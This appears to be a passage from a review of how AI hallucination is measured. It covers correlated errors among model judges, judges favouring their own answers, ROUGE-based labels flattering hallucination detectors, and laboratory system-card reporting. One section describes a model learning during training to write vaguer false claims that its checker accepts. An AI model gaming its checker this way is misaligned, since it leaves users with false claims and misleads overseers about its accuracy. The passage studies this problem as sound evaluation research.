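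Kim and colleagues also had nine judges grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41% for the smaller Qwen. A judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and it rejects right answers that it does not know. As a result, the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

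The test closest to fact-checking is in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, much as a judge model does when it compares a claim with evidence. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had given their own verdict, and the most common one served as the correct answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

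effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. A majority vote of judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

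Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. The models in the panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest, but the trend Goel and colleagues found gives little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

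### Whether other families, methods or sources help

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Gupta and Joshi mention another study in which a method that accounts for correlation between judges did help, but nobody has tested either approach during training.

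The trivia experiment by Tan and colleagues is more encouraging, since a second model seldom shared the errors the first one kept repeating. Trivia questions have many possible wrong answers, while a judge usually chooses between two or three verdicts. A second model may therefore be more useful answering the question itself than voting on a finished answer.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary judge models on about 5,000 judgements that people had also made. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the ordinary judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

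Some of these may not be real mistakes. On most of the sets with graded scales, Jev and all three ordinary judges gave lower scores than the human raters, who may have followed unwritten conventions. Still, passing a decision model's doubtful cases to an ordinary judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Price is a better reason to use decision models, since the ordinary judges cost at least 16 times as much.

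None of these studies gave its judges separate sources to search. Looking things up made ChatGPT a much stricter judge in the FActScore study, but judges that consult the same page share its errors and gaps. Judges that consult different pages still have to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and Kohli's nine judges made shared errors at that step. Separate sources should therefore do more to reduce errors caused by missing evidence than those caused by misreading it.

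### Judges that prefer their own answers

Sharing mistakes with a model is one reason a judge might overrate it. A judge might also favour its own writing. To measure this, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

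bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

The bias is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. If the other models place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Removing the scoring criteria did not eliminate the bias, and revealing the models' names reduced it by 0.09 places. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

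Model judges also favor answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open model families with judges that never graded their own output. An answer still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the others. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%.

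Stricter criteria do not solve the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses tasks where a program can check whether an answer meets each criterion, such as avoiding commas or passing a software test. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. These errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were right, and they may come from GPT-5 misunderstanding a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it. On instruction-following tasks, the bias was much smaller and statistically clear for only two of twelve judges. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias there but did not remove it.

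Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the reported self-preference is really uncertainty. A judge that could not answer a question itself may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of being better, and other models' inferior answers about 32%. Only the difference, about 7 points, counts as self-preference. For Gemma 2 9B, it was about 23 of 44 points. Roughly half of the earlier results they re-examined lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality.

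Uncertainty alone can't explain the result from doctors' questions. If unsure judges ranked at random, the biases of the eight models would average out to zero. But Ansari and colleagues compared the judges with one another and not with doctors, so a model may have ranked its own answer highly because it made the same mistake when judging as when answering. For catching hallucinations, it hardly matters whether the cause is bias or a repeated mistake, because either way the judge lets through errors from models like itself.

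### How word matching flattered hallucination detectors

Measuring a hallucination detector requires knowing which answers are wrong. Many researchers have decided this with ROUGE, a score for how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order. It combines the share of the answer's words that match (P) and the share of the reference's words that match (R):

ROUGE = 2PR / (P + R)

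A common rule counts any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination, which can go wrong in both directions:

| Reference | Answer | ROUGE | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 1.00 | Correct |
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | Hallucination |
| 1 October 1998 | 1 October 1989 | 0.67 | Correct |

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested six detectors on two models' answers to three sets of questions. It scored each detector twice, once using ROUGE to determine which answers were wrong and once using GPT-4o-mini to compare the answers with the references. Three people also labelled 200 answers, deliberately chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. The agreement score with these human labels was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE.

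These are average AUROC scores for four of the detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words, while EigenScore and eRank analyse its internal activity:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B: ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B: judge | Mistral 7B: ROUGE | Mistral 7B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
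| eRank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

EigenScore scored higher than semantic entropy on both models when answers were labelled with ROUGE, but lower with the more accurate labels. The largest drop was for perplexity, whose score on Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9%, but that figure divides by the lower score, and the fall is 31% of the original score. Since guessing scores 0.5, perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

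Simple statistics about answer length also rivalled or beat sophisticated detectors such as semantic entropy. One reason may be that ROUGE penalizes extra words, as with the second Canberra answer, so a detector that reacts to length will appear to find hallucinations even when the long answers are right.

### Training and grading with the same checker

Evaluation is circular when the same kind of checker both trains a model and measures the result. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and half of a model's claims are true. The checker then accepts 60% of all the claims. During training, the model learns to write false claims that are vaguer and harder to reject, so the checker accepts 70% of the false claims. The overall acceptance rate rises to 80%, although half of the claims are still false.

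A checker with the same weakness would report the same 20-point gain. Most of the training studies described so far took some precaution against this:

| Safeguard | Example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different grader model | Chen and colleagues at Meta ran VeriScore with different models in training and testing | Gains that depend on one model's quirks | Mistakes the models share, and faults in VeriScore itself |
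| Different procedure | Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded answers without contradictions but tested for unsupported claims | False claims that only the training rule lets through | Errors in how both judges read evidence |
| Blind comparison of answers | Meta's win rates against the original model | Padding, vagueness and irrelevant detail | Confident falsehoods that the judge also believes |
| Fixed answer key | F-DPO's test on common misconceptions | Gains that exist only in the training checker's scores | Errors in long answers |

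A human audit adds the most information when it covers claims the checker has accepted. In the example, 25% of accepted claims are false before training and 44% afterwards. People who checked 100 accepted claims from each version of the model without knowing which was which would probably notice the difference. In practice, human checks of FactTune's medical answers found a smaller improvement than FActScore did.

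People need good evidence and enough time, though, as the specialists' mistakes in the *DeepFact* study showed. Researchers also have to repeat an audit as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If the weak model is wrong 40% of the time and the strong one 20%, the checker would find errors in about 27% and 3% of their answers, so a twofold improvement would look like an eightfold one. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers name the grader used for the final test separately from the one used in training, and measure the training checker's errors at the start and the end.

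### How laboratories report hallucination

Laboratories publish their own measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One of the more informative designs dates from 2025. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives three figures for each model:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
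|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model reduced its errors by making fewer claims. The gpt-5-main model made fewer errors than GPT-4o, but it gave 13% fewer correct claims. The percentages are uncertain because human raters disagreed with OpenAI's grader on a quarter of claims, a rate far higher than the error rates in the table. Differences between models are probably more reliable than the exact rates, provided the grader treats the models alike.

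Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes a multilingual test that counts wrong answers separately from "Unsure" replies. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of the card, the model answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. If the rest were correct, it was right on about 33% of all questions and wrong on about 27% of those it attempted. The error rate is therefore low in large part because the model often abstained. On another test in the card, Mythos Preview rejected false premises in questions 80.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 76.0% of the time. Anthropic had made this test harder, so neither figure is comparable with those in earlier cards.

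System cards are hard to compare over time on other measures as well as hallucination. In its section on harmful requests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its results with scores from older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. It reports new scores for some earlier models to allow comparison under the same conditions. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, less than three weeks after publication because of a faulty configuration. A trend in hallucination is therefore more convincing when the laboratory has run the old and new models on the same test with the same grader.

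### Benchmarks that people have verified

Some factuality benchmarks, including FACTORY, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, rely on people to verify questions or answers. Errors in reference answers are common enough to make this checking worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that errors affect 11% of the reference solutions in a widely used programming test and about 20% of the labels in a collection of mathematical reasoning steps. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, and one that makes the same mistakes as the key can score higher.

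That risk is greater when models help write the answer key. Kohli avoided a newer version of one benchmark because the correct labels in its factuality section came partly from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. In Kohli's own test, the errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.59. By the formula for effective votes, the two models count as only about 1.3 independent judges.

A grader can make mistakes even with a correct answer key. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four versions of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were equal in value to the reference but written differently. Even so, matching a short factual answer to a verified key is much easier than judging a claim without one. Long answers rarely have a complete key, so an automated checker has to judge most of their claims without one, even when people have verified every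 question.
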